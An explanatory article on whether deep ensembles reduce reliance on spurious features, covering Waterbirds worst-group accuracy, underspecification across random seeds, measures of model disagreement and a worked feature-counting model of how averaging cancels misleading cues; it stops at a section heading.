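# Ensembles as a baseline against spurious correlations and as a source of uncertainty estimates

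## Spurious correlations, distribution shift and ensembles

An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task whose predictions are combined, usually by averaging. Practitioners have long used ensembles because the combined prediction tends to be more accurate than a single model's. Researchers also hope that, on data unlike the training data, averaging will reduce the effect of misleading cues that individual models have learned, and that disagreement among the models will indicate which predictions are unreliable. Most of the evidence on both points comes from image classifiers of small or moderate size and may not apply to today's largest models.

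### How ordinary training picks up a misleading cue

The standard way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It searches for the parameters θ that make the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

θ̂ = argmin over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input such as a photograph, yᵢ is its label, and the loss ℓ grows as the model gives less probability to the right label. The model can lower the average loss by using any pattern that helps predict the labels. Suppose nearly all the cows in a set of animal photographs stand on grass. A patch of green then predicts "cow" almost as well as the animal's shape does and may be easier to detect, and nothing in the formula favours the shape.

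Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, illustrated this by running three cow photographs through a commercial labelling service. For cows on an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one picture of cows by the sea, it returned labels such as "beach" and "seashore" but no animal. For another seaside picture, its most specific animal label was "mammal".

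The shape of the animal is an invariant feature, which means it predicts the label in both training and deployment. Grass is a spurious feature, which means it predicts the label in training but not reliably in deployment. A decision rule that relies on a spurious feature is a shortcut. A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Data from the training distribution are in-distribution, and data from a different distribution are out-of-distribution.

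Developers usually test a model on examples they set aside at random from the same collection, and those examples show cows on grass too. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the problem with a three-layer network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve this task in at least three ways: by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It did very well on test images with the same layout, but all three rules work on those images, so the result didn't show which one it had learned. When the researchers broke the link between shape and location, its accuracy fell to random guessing because it had learned to go by location.

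Beery and colleagues tested a classifier at a more realistic scale, using images from camera traps, the fixed cameras that photograph passing wildlife. They trained it on images from ten locations. It misclassified 19.06% of images taken at those locations on other days and 41.04% of images from nine new locations. Cropping each image to the animal lowered these errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error at new locations was still more than double the error at familiar ones. Cropping removes most of the scenery, so something else must also differ between locations (lighting and camera type are obvious candidates). Spurious backgrounds are only one of the ways a distribution shift can do harm.

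### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, isolated the background effect by constructing a dataset, Waterbirds. They cut birds out of one photograph collection and pasted them onto landscapes from another. The label says whether the bird is a waterbird or a landbird, and the background is either water (ocean or lake) or land (forest). In the training set 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background. Label and background together define four groups, whose sizes *ExMap* (2024) lists:

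| Group | Training images | Test images | Is a background-only rule right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | Yes |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | No |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | No |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | Yes |

A rule that classifies birds by background alone is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%. On the test set, which splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, it scores 50% overall and 0% in two of the groups.

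This is why Sagawa and colleagues reported worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where the model is least accurate. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50, a mid-sized image network, on Waterbirds with ERM. Its average accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The average can be this much higher because it weights each test group by its share of the training set, to estimate accuracy on data like the training data. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that set, so if they are the worst group, getting 40% of them wrong lowers the average by less than half a percentage point.

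The gap between average and worst-group accuracy is even wider under other training settings in the same paper. With a strong penalty on large parameters, ERM reached 95.7% on average and 21.3% on the worst group. When the researchers stopped training after one pass through the data, it reached 93.8% and 6.7%. The gap also appears in tasks other than bird classification. A classifier of hair colour in celebrity portraits, where few blond people are men, scored 94.8% on average and 41.1% on its worst group. A BERT model that judged whether one sentence contradicts another scored 82.5% and 65.7%; in its training data, words like "never" are correlated with contradiction.

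These figures are out of date, although Waterbirds is still in use, for example in *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025). *ExMap* reports 76.8% worst-group accuracy and 98.1% mean accuracy for plain ERM. The worst-group figures in the two reports differ by almost 17 points, even though both are for the same untreated method on the same dataset. A claimed gain over ERM therefore means little unless the same people trained both models under comparable settings.

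### Partial and complete correlation

A spurious correlation is partial if some training examples break it and complete if none do. The correlation between bird and background in Waterbirds is partial, because 240 training images break it. *Complexity Matters* (2024) varies the strength of the correlation in synthetic data by mixing examples where the spurious feature agrees with the true one and examples where it disagrees. The strength is set by a constant λ. At λ = 0.5 the spurious feature carries no information about the label, and at λ = 1 the correlation is complete. Waterbirds would have a λ of about 0.95.

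When the correlation is partial, the training data include exceptions that a rule based on the shortcut gets wrong. On the Waterbirds training images, any rule that uses only the background has at least 5% error, whereas a rule based on the bird can in principle reach zero. But a large network can fit the exceptions without learning the general rule from them. The ERM model with 60.0% worst-group accuracy had classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. It plausibly relied on the background for most images and memorised many of the rest. Methods that train on group labels (annotations of each image's background) can make better use of the exceptions, and Sagawa and colleagues reached 91.4% worst-group accuracy that way.

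Delete those 240 images and the situation changes in kind. Both rules now fit the training data perfectly, and nothing in the data favours the bird over the background. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, describe the predicament with what they call the ε-optimal set:

F^ε = { f in F : L(f) ≤ ε }

F is the set of all functions the model could implement, L(f) is the expected loss of f on the training distribution, and ε is a small number. The set {f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ ε} contains every function that performs well in-distribution. For example, if all the cows in the training data stand on grass and all the camels on sand, it contains both a classifier of animals and a classifier of backgrounds. No amount of held-out data from the same source helps to tell them apart, because their predictions on it are nearly identical. A single labelled photograph of a cow in the desert would,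 but it has to come from outside the training distribution.

Infinitely many functions fit a fixed training set perfectly, and developers have only limited control over which of them the training procedure finds (*The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, 2024). When a shortcut and the intended rule agree on every training example, the inductive biases of the network and its training procedure determine which one it learns. An ensemble of such networks is trained on the same data, which contain no examples that distinguish the two.

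### The deep ensemble

The standard recipe for an ensemble of neural networks comes from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016).

1. Choose one network architecture and a number of members M. The default they recommend is 5.
2. Give each member its own random seed. The seed determines the member's initial parameters and the order in which it sees the training examples.
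3. Train each member separately on the whole training set, with a loss that is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model does best under it by reporting the true probabilities. The usual cross-entropy loss qualifies.
4. For a new input x, run all M members and average the probabilities they give to each label y: p(y|x) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(y|x).

Suppose five ensemble members classify an image of a landbird over water, and their probabilities for "waterbird" are 0.9, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The average is 0.4, so the ensemble correctly predicts "landbird", although the first member alone would have predicted "waterbird" with a probability of 0.9.

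Older ensemble methods often train each member on a random resample of the data to make the members differ more. Such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their networks worse, so they relied on random initialisation and shuffling for variety. They also proposed training on inputs slightly perturbed to raise the loss (adversarial training), but concluded that this was not always necessary, and a plain deep ensemble omits it.

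An ensemble of M networks requires training and storing all M and running each one for every prediction, although the training can be done in parallel. The improvement from each added member shrinks quickly. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the error rate of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' networks fell from 22.2% with one member to 19.1% with five, and then only to 18.7% with ten. These errors were measured on in-distribution images, so they don't show how well the ensemble performs when a shortcut no longer predicts the label.

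Weight averaging combines two networks of the same architecture into one by averaging their parameters θ₁ and θ₂. The resulting network's output, f(x; (θ₁+θ₂)/2), in general differs from the average of the two networks' outputs. In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) count weight averaging as a kind of ensemble and draw much of their evidence from it, so their weight-averaging results need to be separated from their output-averaging results.

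### What makes it a baseline

A baseline is a simple method that more complex methods should outperform to justify their complexity. *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Hidayat, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from TU Delft, proposes deep ensembles as a baseline because they need no labels for the spurious feature. They can therefore be used without knowing in advance that, for example, backgrounds are the problem. There is also some reason to expect them to perform reasonably well, since *Adaptive Group Robust Ensemble Knowledge Distillation* (Kenfack, Aïvodji and Kahou, 2024) cites earlier findings that plain deep ensembles can improve worst-group accuracy.

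Comparisons with this baseline can easily be unfair to either side. Many competing methods train without group labels but, as Kenfack and colleagues point out, still use a small validation set with group labels to choose their settings, which puts an ensemble tuned without those labels at a disadvantage. Such tuning is unusually easy on Waterbirds because its creators balanced the backgrounds in the validation set. They warned that validation data in a typical application would be as skewed as the training data. The comparison can also favor the ensemble, because five networks have five times the parameters of one. Hidayat found that a single larger network with a matching number of parameters can outperform a small ensemble. An ensemble should therefore be compared with one larger model as well as with one of its members.

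The case for deep ensembles rests on two claims. The first, argued by Lin and colleagues, is that when the members rely on many different spurious features, averaging makes each feature count for less in the combined prediction. The second is that disagreement between members measures uncertainty. Five members whose answers average 0.4 but range from 0.2 to 0.9 should prompt more caution than five that all answer 0.4. Both claims hold only if the members rely on different cues, and Lee and colleagues doubt that they do in ordinary ensembles, because every member has the same bias towards simple functions.

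## What makes two models functionally different

Two models are functionally different if they give different predictions for some inputs. How different they are depends on which inputs one considers. For a distribution of inputs Q, the disagreement rate of models f and g is the probability that they choose different labels for an input drawn from Q:

d(f, g) = P(f(x) ≠ g(x)), with x drawn from Q

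If one model classifies every Waterbirds image correctly using the bird, and another uses only the background, they disagree on 5% of the training images and 50% of the test images. An ensemble's behaviour after a distribution shift depends on its members' disagreement on the shifted data, which developers usually can't measure in advance.

### Parameters, accuracy and familiar data

Two models can have different parameters and still compute the same function. For example, swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of parameters but not the outputs. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) therefore uses "mode" to mean a distinct function rather than a distinct set of parameters.

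Two models can have equal accuracy and still be different functions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) gives the example of two models with 50% accuracy that misclassify completely different inputs. Models with different accuracies must disagree on some inputs. If one is right on 90% of inputs and the other on 80%, they disagree on at least 10%.

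Models that agree on data like the training data can still disagree elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a standard epidemic model that has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the first weeks of data determine only that difference. For instance, β = 0.3 with D = 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but the model's equations predict that about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first version and about 4.5% in the second. The version that the fitting procedure returns depends on its starting value of D.

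### Measuring the difference

The disagreement rate needs no labels, so it is easy to compute on new data. It is hard to interpret by itself because accurate models have little room to disagree. Fort and colleagues work out how much disagreement to expect if two models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ make their mistakes independently, on a task with C classes and with all wrong labels equally likely:

d_ind = a₁(1 − a₂) + a₂(1 − a₁) + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)(C − 2)/(C − 1)

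The first two terms cover inputs that only one model gets right. The last covers inputs that both get wrong in different ways. Dividing the observed rate by this one gives a measure of agreement beyond what the two accuracies imply:

κ = 1 − d/d_ind

κ is 1 if the models always agree, 0 if they agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and negative if they agree less often than that. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, takes this form when only the predicted labels are available. The full version uses the models' probabilities, so it treats 51% and 49% for the same label as nearly the same prediction.

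The correlation of errors looks only at whether each model is right or wrong. If e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates and w is the share of inputs that both models get wrong, it is:

r = (w − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

In the following invented example, three models classify ten images of cows, camels and horses. All three are right on images 1 to 6, and each is right on eight of the ten.

| Image | True label | Model A | Model B | Model C |
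|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | cow | camel | cow | cow |
| 8 | cow | camel | camel | cow |
| 9 | camel | camel | cow | horse |
| 10 | camel | camel | camel | cow |

With these accuracies d_ind is 0.34, and the measures come out as follows.

| Pair | Disagreement rate d | Error correlation r | Agreement beyond accuracy κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| B and C | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
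| A and C | 0.40 | −0.25 | −0.18 |

The first two pairs have the same error correlation because the models in each pair fail together on one image. But A and B give the same wrong label for image 8, whereas B and C give different wrong labels for image 9. This difference affects only d and κ.

Correlated errors limit what averaging can achieve. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, build on an older formula for the expected squared error of an ensemble with M members:

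bias² + variance/M + covariance × (M − 1)/M

The variance is how much a prediction varies from one training run to another, and the covariance is how much two members' predictions vary together. With five members and a variance of 1, the variance and covariance terms add up to 0.2 if the members are uncorrelated, and to 0.84 if the correlation between them is 0.8. Averaging the members doesn't reduce the bias, which is the error they share on average.

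### Networks that differ only in their seed

Changing the random seed is the mildest way to make ensemble members differ, and the only one that a plain deep ensemble uses. Fort and colleagues studied its effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Networks trained with different seeds reached similar accuracies but made clearly different predictions. By contrast, some networks derived from a single training run, either by saving it at different stages or by perturbing its parameters, made similar predictions even though their parameters were far apart. On pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, the average divergence between predicted probabilities (zero for identical predictions) was 0.384 for separate runs, 0.153 for different stages of one run and 0.034 for one kind of perturbation.

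Fort and colleagues explain this with the loss landscape, the training loss pictured as a surface over all possible parameter settings. Separate runs end in different regions of low loss, and the loss rises along the straight line between them. Curved paths of low loss connect the regions, but the predictions change along these paths while the accuracy hardly changes. A recent review, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), still gives this explanation for the success of deep ensembles. It leaves open whether the networks rely on different cues or only draw slightly different boundaries using the same cues.

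In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) tested networks on a known shortcut. They fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, varying only the initial parameters of a small final classifier and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out sentence pairs, and two models chose the same label 93.1% of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed about 72% of the time, so κ was roughly 0.75.

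The researchers then tested the models on HANS, a test set designed to make shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made up only of its words. This fails when subject and object are swapped, since "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. Accuracy on such sentences ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%, so the seed evidently affected how much a model relied on word overlap. On a related type with passive sentences, however, no model got more than 4% right, so changing the seed barely helped. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues, which found that models that handled word overlap and models that failed lie in separate low regions of the loss landscape.

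D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They retrained networks and tested them on kinds of data that the training set did not cover. Fifty ResNet-50 networks had a mean accuracy of 75.9% on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the mean was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. Accuracy on the clean images did not predict which networks would be most accurate on the pixelated ones.

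Pairs of these networks disagreed on 16.0% of ImageNet images and on 50.9% of images from ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings. Much of the increase comes from the drop in accuracy, to 25.9% on ObjectNet. κ, which allows for accuracy, still falls from about 0.62 to 0.45, though part of that change may be because ObjectNet covers fewer classes. A larger network pretrained on many more images showed the same pattern with less disagreement, 6.4% on ImageNet and 25.3% on ObjectNet.

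The same paper's clearest evidence about cues comes from language models. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times, fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are, and measured how strongly each model associated professions with women or men. The correlation between these associations and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, while performance on the rating task stayed between 0.87 and 0.90.

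Seeds can produce such differences only if the training data don't determine which cue a model uses. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification and contrast it with structural failures, where using the spurious feature improves accuracy on the training distribution. Their example is a skin lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have used information that the photograph lacks, so the most accurate classifier for such photographs has to use the marks, and retraining with another seed would not remove the problem.

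Newer work finds large seed effects in some systems and small ones in others. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech recogniser built on a language model of about two billion parameters, using six seeds. All runs started from identical parameters, so the seed mainly changed the order of the training data. Word error rates differed by only 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from the training collection, but by 8.57 points on a different collection, Common Voice. The seed that did best on the held-out recordings did worst on Common Voice. More, and more varied, training data reduced but did not eliminate the seed's influence on the error gaps between demographic groups. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) reports stable results for three seeds of small language models on grammatical tests. On a learning score from 0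 to 1, the gap between the best and worst seed had a median of 0.020 and a 90th percentile of 0.160. However, three seeds may be too few to reveal a solution that only one run in ten reaches.

Some apparent seed effects are noise from small test sets. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the smaller BERT model on one task. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 with unlimited test data. For the larger BERT model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of that variation was real. Test-set noise can't plausibly explain a range from 0% to 66%, but it can explain smaller differences. When D'Amour and colleagues compared skin classifiers across skin types, they found that sampling noise could account for most of the extra variation. *Accounting for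 Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) concludes that, because of seed variation, medical imaging researchers need stronger evidence to claim that one model outperforms another.

### Stronger sources of difference

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, ranked several sources of difference between models. They paired a ResNet-50 with other ImageNet classifiers from a pool of 82 models and counted the images that only one model in each pair classified correctly. They mostly used models with accuracies between 74% and 78%, so that differences in accuracy would not distort the count. The count was lowest when the other model was a ResNet-50 trained with a different random seed. It was progressively higher for models with different hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), architectures and training objectives,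 and highest for models trained on a different dataset.

The gains from averaging grew in the same order. The ResNet-50 was 76.5% accurate and ALIGN, a model trained on a huge collection of images with accompanying text, was 75.5%. Together they reached 83.4%. CLIP, a similar image-and-text model, did better than the ResNet-50 on man-made objects and worse on nature, which suggests that different training data led to different strengths. These results are for ImageNet's own test images, so the ranking may not hold after a distribution shift.

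They did not test members trained on different subsets of one dataset, and the effect of subsets seems to depend on how much data there is. Ross, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, trained networks with a single hidden layer on five small to medium-sized tabular datasets and tested them on the points farthest from the centre. When only the seed changed, the members' errors had correlations of 0.9 to 1, so a new seed may make almost no difference in a small, shallow network. Randomly resampling the training data lowered the correlation to 0.6 or 0.7 on the three smallest datasets and left it at 0.9 on the other two.

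Pretraining matters because members fine-tuned from one pretrained network start with the same learned features. McCoy and colleagues suspected that their BERT models would have varied even more if they had pretrained each one separately. D'Amour and colleagues did pretrain models separately and found that the pretraining seed also affected how much a model relied on gender.

The most direct way to make members functionally different is to give them different inputs. For example, one member might see only the bird in an image and another only the background, so the two can't share a cue. But the developer has to know which cues to separate, which a deep ensemble does not require.

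### Local independence

Disagreement rates and error correlations depend on the inputs that someone has collected. Ross and colleagues instead define difference by what happens when an input moves slightly away from a data point. Let x_g be the point within a small distance ε of x at which the output of model g is greatest. Models f and g are locally independent at x if

f(x_g) = f(x)

This means the small step that raises g the most leaves f unchanged. The models are locally independent overall if this holds at every x for some small enough ε.

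The direction in which g rises fastest is its input gradient ∇g(x), which lists how quickly the output changes with each input value. After a small step in that direction, the change in f is proportional to the dot product ∇f(x)·∇g(x). Local independence therefore requires the two gradients to be orthogonal, or at right angles. Ross and colleagues measure departures from this by the squared cosine of the angle between them, averaged over the data:

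cos²(∇f, ∇g) = (∇f·∇g)² / (|∇f|² |∇g|²)

Suppose an input has two numbers, s for the shape of an animal and b for the greenness of the background. The model f = 3s + b has gradient (3, 1), and g = s + 3b has gradient (1, 3). The cosine of the angle between the gradients is 6/10, so the measure is 0.36. The measure is 0 when one model uses only s and the other only b, and 1 when both use only s.

The gradients are computed at points in the dataset, but they describe how the models begin to diverge where there are no data. On the tabular datasets, the measure roughly matched the correlation of errors on held-out inputs, except when the researchers trained the ensemble members to make the measure small.

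Using gradients in this way assumes that every small change to an input yields another realistic input, which Ross and colleagues acknowledge is a significant simplification. Most small changes to a photograph's pixels only add noise. Models with orthogonal gradients can also rely on the same cue. For example, two models might both classify birds by background, one using the left half of the picture and the other the right half. Their gradients are orthogonal because they use different pixels, yet both models misclassify a landbird surrounded by water.

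### Two models that agree on every test input

If every cow in a test set stands on grass and every camel on sand, a model that recognises animals and one that recognises backgrounds can both classify every image correctly. Their disagreement rate is then 0, and their error correlation and κ are undefined, because with no errors both formulas divide zero by zero. If a few test images are mislabelled, both models get the same ones "wrong", so the error correlation and κ both equal 1, as they would for two copies of one model.

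The two models are functionally different all the same, because they would disagree about a cow on sand. No statistic based on their predictions for the available images can show it. Their input gradients might, since one model's output responds to the pixels of the animal and the other's to the pixels of the ground. (If two models agreed on every possible input and differed only in their internal steps, they would be the same function, and combining them would gain nothing.)

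Ross and colleagues built simple two-dimensional datasets with gaps, so that two classifiers can agree on every training point while disagreeing everywhere in the gaps. But networks that differed only in their random seed learned almost identical boundaries. An ensemble therefore won't necessarily contain both solutions, even when the training data permit them.

A developer can look for the difference between two models by changing only one property of an image, such as the background, but this requires guessing which property matters. To avoid guessing, the developer can measure how often the models disagree on unlabelled images from the deployment setting, provided that these include some cows on sand.

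## How averaging cancels spurious features

Averaging can correct a mistake even when every member gets the input wrong, provided the members are wrong in different ways. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier of dogs, cows and camels. In the training photographs, dogs are black and stand on floors, cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and camels are brown and stand on sand. One member relies on the animal's shape and the background, the other on the animal's shape and its fur. Both classify the training photographs correctly, but both misclassify a brown dog on grass:

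| | Dog | Cow | Camel | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member using shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | Cow |
| Member using shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | Camel |
| Mean | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Dog |

Both members give "dog" 0.4 because of the animal's shape, so the mean is also 0.4. The grass adds 0.6 to "cow" in one member and nothing in the other, so averaging halves its effect. Averaging also halves the effect of the brown fur on "camel".

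### What the example assumes

A spurious feature "points to" a class if its value went with that class in training, as grass went with cows. The argument then has five premises:

1. There are several spurious features.
2. The members rely on different ones.
3. The members share the invariant evidence, or each contributes some of its own.
4. After the shift, the spurious features do not all point to the same wrong class.
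5. The members are about equally confident.

The errors in the example no longer cancel if a premise fails. If both members use the background, both score the dog (0.4, 0.6, 0), so their mean is the same. They also get these scores if they use different cues but the dog has dotted fur, because grass and dotted fur both point to "cow".

Averaging can give the right prediction even when the invariant evidence is weaker than the spurious evidence, but only up to a point. Suppose each of two members gives a score of v to the dog and 1 − v to its own wrong class. A single member is right only if v is above 1/2. The mean gives each wrong class (1 − v)/2, so it is right whenever v is above 1/3. Averaging therefore corrects the prediction when v is between 1/3 and 1/2. Below 1/3, the mean is wrong even though the members' mistakes still differ, because the shape contributes too little to the dog's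 score.

Multiplying all of one member's scores by c shows the effect of unequal confidence. The mean is right only if c lies between 1/2 and 2. Outside that range, the more confident member's mistake makes the mean wrong.

A deep ensemble can lose the benefit of averaging if its members are all very confident in their mistakes, even when they are equally confident. Lin and colleagues average raw scores (logits), whereas a deep ensemble first converts each member's scores to probabilities, usually by exponentiating them and rescaling them to sum to 1. If the scores in the table are raw scores, dog has the highest average either way. But multiplying them all by ten changes the first member's probabilities to roughly 0.12 for dog, 0.88 for cow and 0.00 for camel. The mean probabilities are then 0.12, 0.44 and 0.44, so dog loses, although it still has the highest mean raw score.

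### Counting the features that point the wrong way

Lin and colleagues generalise the example to a model with three classes and any number of invariant and spurious features. In training, every feature points to the true class, so the spurious correlations are perfect. After the shift, the invariant features still point to the true class, but with probability p each spurious feature instead points to one of the three classes at random. Since the random class may be the true one, a spurious feature points to the true class with probability 1 − 2p/3 and to each wrong class with probability p/3.

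Each member uses some of the features and learns from unlimited training data how to weight them. The model also assumes that all features are equally strong and do not overlap (they are orthogonal vectors of length 1), and that there is little noise. A member's score for a class is then the number of features it uses that point to that class. Averaging two members' outputs picks the same class as adding their counts, because halving every total doesn't change which is largest.

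In their first worked example, each of two members uses two invariant and three spurious features, with none in common. At p = 0.9, a spurious feature points to the true class with probability 0.4 and to each wrong class with probability 0.3. The two invariant features give the true class a count of at least 2, so a wrong class can beat it only if all three spurious features point to that class. If two point to one wrong class and the third to the other, the true class and the leading wrong class tie at 2, and the noise decides between them. Counting half of the ties as errors gives a member's error rate:

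2(p/3)³ + ½ × 6(p/3)³ = 5p³/27, which is 13.5% at p = 0.9

The ensemble has four invariant and six spurious features. A wrong class now wins outright only if at least five spurious features point to it and none points to the true class. It ties if five point to it and one to the true class, or if four point to it and two to the other wrong class. The error rate is then:

2p⁵/81 + 17p⁶/729, which is 2.7% at p = 0.9

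| At p = 0.9 | A wrong class wins | Tie | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member | 5.4% | 16.2% | 13.5% |
| Ensemble of two | 1.0% | 3.4% | 2.7% |

The paper's Proposition 1 gives the single-member error as p³/9, or 8.1%, but this counts only the errors from ties. The correct figure is 13.5%, from the 5p³/27 derived in the appendix. It agrees with the paper's simulation, in which a single member was 86.6% accurate and the ensemble 97.4%. Averaging therefore cuts the error to about a fifth in this example, rather than the third implied by the formula in Proposition 1.

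The brown dog on grass is one case of this model. If one member's three spurious features all point to "cow" and the other's all point to "camel", the counts for dog, cow and camel are (2, 3, 0) and (2, 0, 3). Their sum, (4, 3, 3), has the same proportions as the mean scores in the first table.

These error rates are averages over possible shifts. A single random draw determines where each spurious feature points for all the dogs in the new data, so a member classifies nearly all of them correctly under some shifts and hardly any under others. Averaging the members makes such widespread failures rarer but does not rule them out.

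### How shared features limit the gain

With many features, counting every combination becomes impractical, so Lin and colleagues use a normal approximation. Consider the margin by which the true class beats one particular wrong class. Each invariant feature adds 1 to it. Each spurious feature adds 1, 0 or −1, with an average of 1 − p. A member with nᵥ invariant and nₛ spurious features thus has an average margin of nᵥ + (1 − p)nₛ, while the random variation in the margin grows with √nₛ. Accuracy depends on the ratio of the two. For a single member, Proposition 2 states:

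accuracy = F(t), with t = (nᵥ + (1 − p)nₛ) / √nₛ

F is an increasing function that depends on p and the number of classes. It gives the probability that the true class scores higher than every wrong one.

For two members, with features nᵥ, nₛ and nᵥ′, nₛ′, of which they share nₛₒ spurious features, output averaging gives:

t = (nᵥ + nᵥ′ + (1 − p)(nₛ + nₛ′)) / √(nₛ + nₛ′ + 2nₛₒ)

The shared features appear in the denominator because they count twice in the total. Doubling a random quantity quadruples its variance, whereas adding two independent quantities of equal variance only doubles the variance.

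Now suppose the two members use equal numbers of features and share a fraction r of their spurious ones, so that nₛₒ = r nₛ. The numerator is 2(nᵥ + (1 − p)nₛ) and the denominator is √(2nₛ(1 + r)). Dividing by a single member's t shows that averaging multiplies t by:

√(2/(1 + r))

The factor is 1.41 if the members share no spurious features, 1.15 if they share half, and 1 if they share all of them.

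The same result follows from the variance and covariance terms in the formula that Ramé and colleagues use. If the errors of M members each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, those terms add up to:

σ²(r + (1 − r)/M)

In the counting model, the correlation between two members' random variation is exactly the fraction of spurious features they share. For M = 2, the variance falls to σ²(1 + r)/2. The average margin stays the same, so its ratio to the standard deviation grows by √(2/(1 + r)), as before. For larger ensembles the factor is 1/√(r + (1 − r)/M):

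| Fraction shared by each pair | 2 members | 5 members | 16 members | Unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 2.24 | 4.00 | No limit |
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.58 | 1.84 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.29 | 1.37 | 1.41 |
| 0.75 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.14 | 1.15 |

Averaging two members that share no spurious features cancels at least as much of the spurious features' effect as averaging any number of members when each pair shares half of theirs. A developer who already has five members can therefore gain more by making them rely on different cues than by training another ten.

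Even a little overlap raises the error substantially in small cases. Lin and colleagues also work out an example in which the two members still use two invariant and three spurious features each, but share one of each kind. At p = 0.9, the error of the averaged outputs is 5.4%, twice what it was without overlap. The increase comes entirely from the shared spurious feature, since members that share an invariant feature still contribute two features each that point to the true class.

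The members of an ensemble need not be equally good, but one that has learned no invariant features can make the ensemble worse than its best member. Suppose one member has five invariant and 20 spurious features, and the other has 20 different spurious features and no invariant ones. At p = 0.9, the better member has t = 1.57 and the ensemble has t = 1.42. If the weaker member has one invariant feature, the ensemble's t rises to 1.58, about equal to the better member's. With five, it rises to 2.21.

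### Why two classes are harder

With only two classes, averaging the members' outputs can correct a mistake only if at least one member classifies the input correctly. If every member gives the wrong class a probability above one half, the mean is also above one half. Averaging raw scores has the same limit. On Waterbirds, which has two classes, if all five members of an ensemble classify a landbird over water as a waterbird, the ensemble does too.

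With three classes, two misleading spurious features can point to different wrong classes and so counteract each other, as the grass and the brown fur did. With two classes, all misleading spurious features point to the same wrong class, so only the invariant features and the spurious features that still point to the correct class can counteract them.

In a two-class version of the counting example, averaging removes about a third of the errors, compared with four fifths in the three-class version. The chance that a spurious feature points the wrong way is still 0.6, as in the three-class example at p = 0.9. A member with two invariant and three spurious features errs when all three spurious features are wrong, which has a probability of 0.6³, or 21.6%. An ensemble of two such members, with no features in common, errs if all six spurious features are wrong. If exactly five are wrong, it ties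 and errs half the time. Its error rate is therefore 0.6⁶ + ½ × 6 × 0.6⁵ × 0.4, or 14.0%.

Results from tasks with many classes, such as ImageNet, may therefore overstate how much an ensemble can help with a two-class decision, such as whether a lesion is cancerous.

### A test with 32 coloured patches

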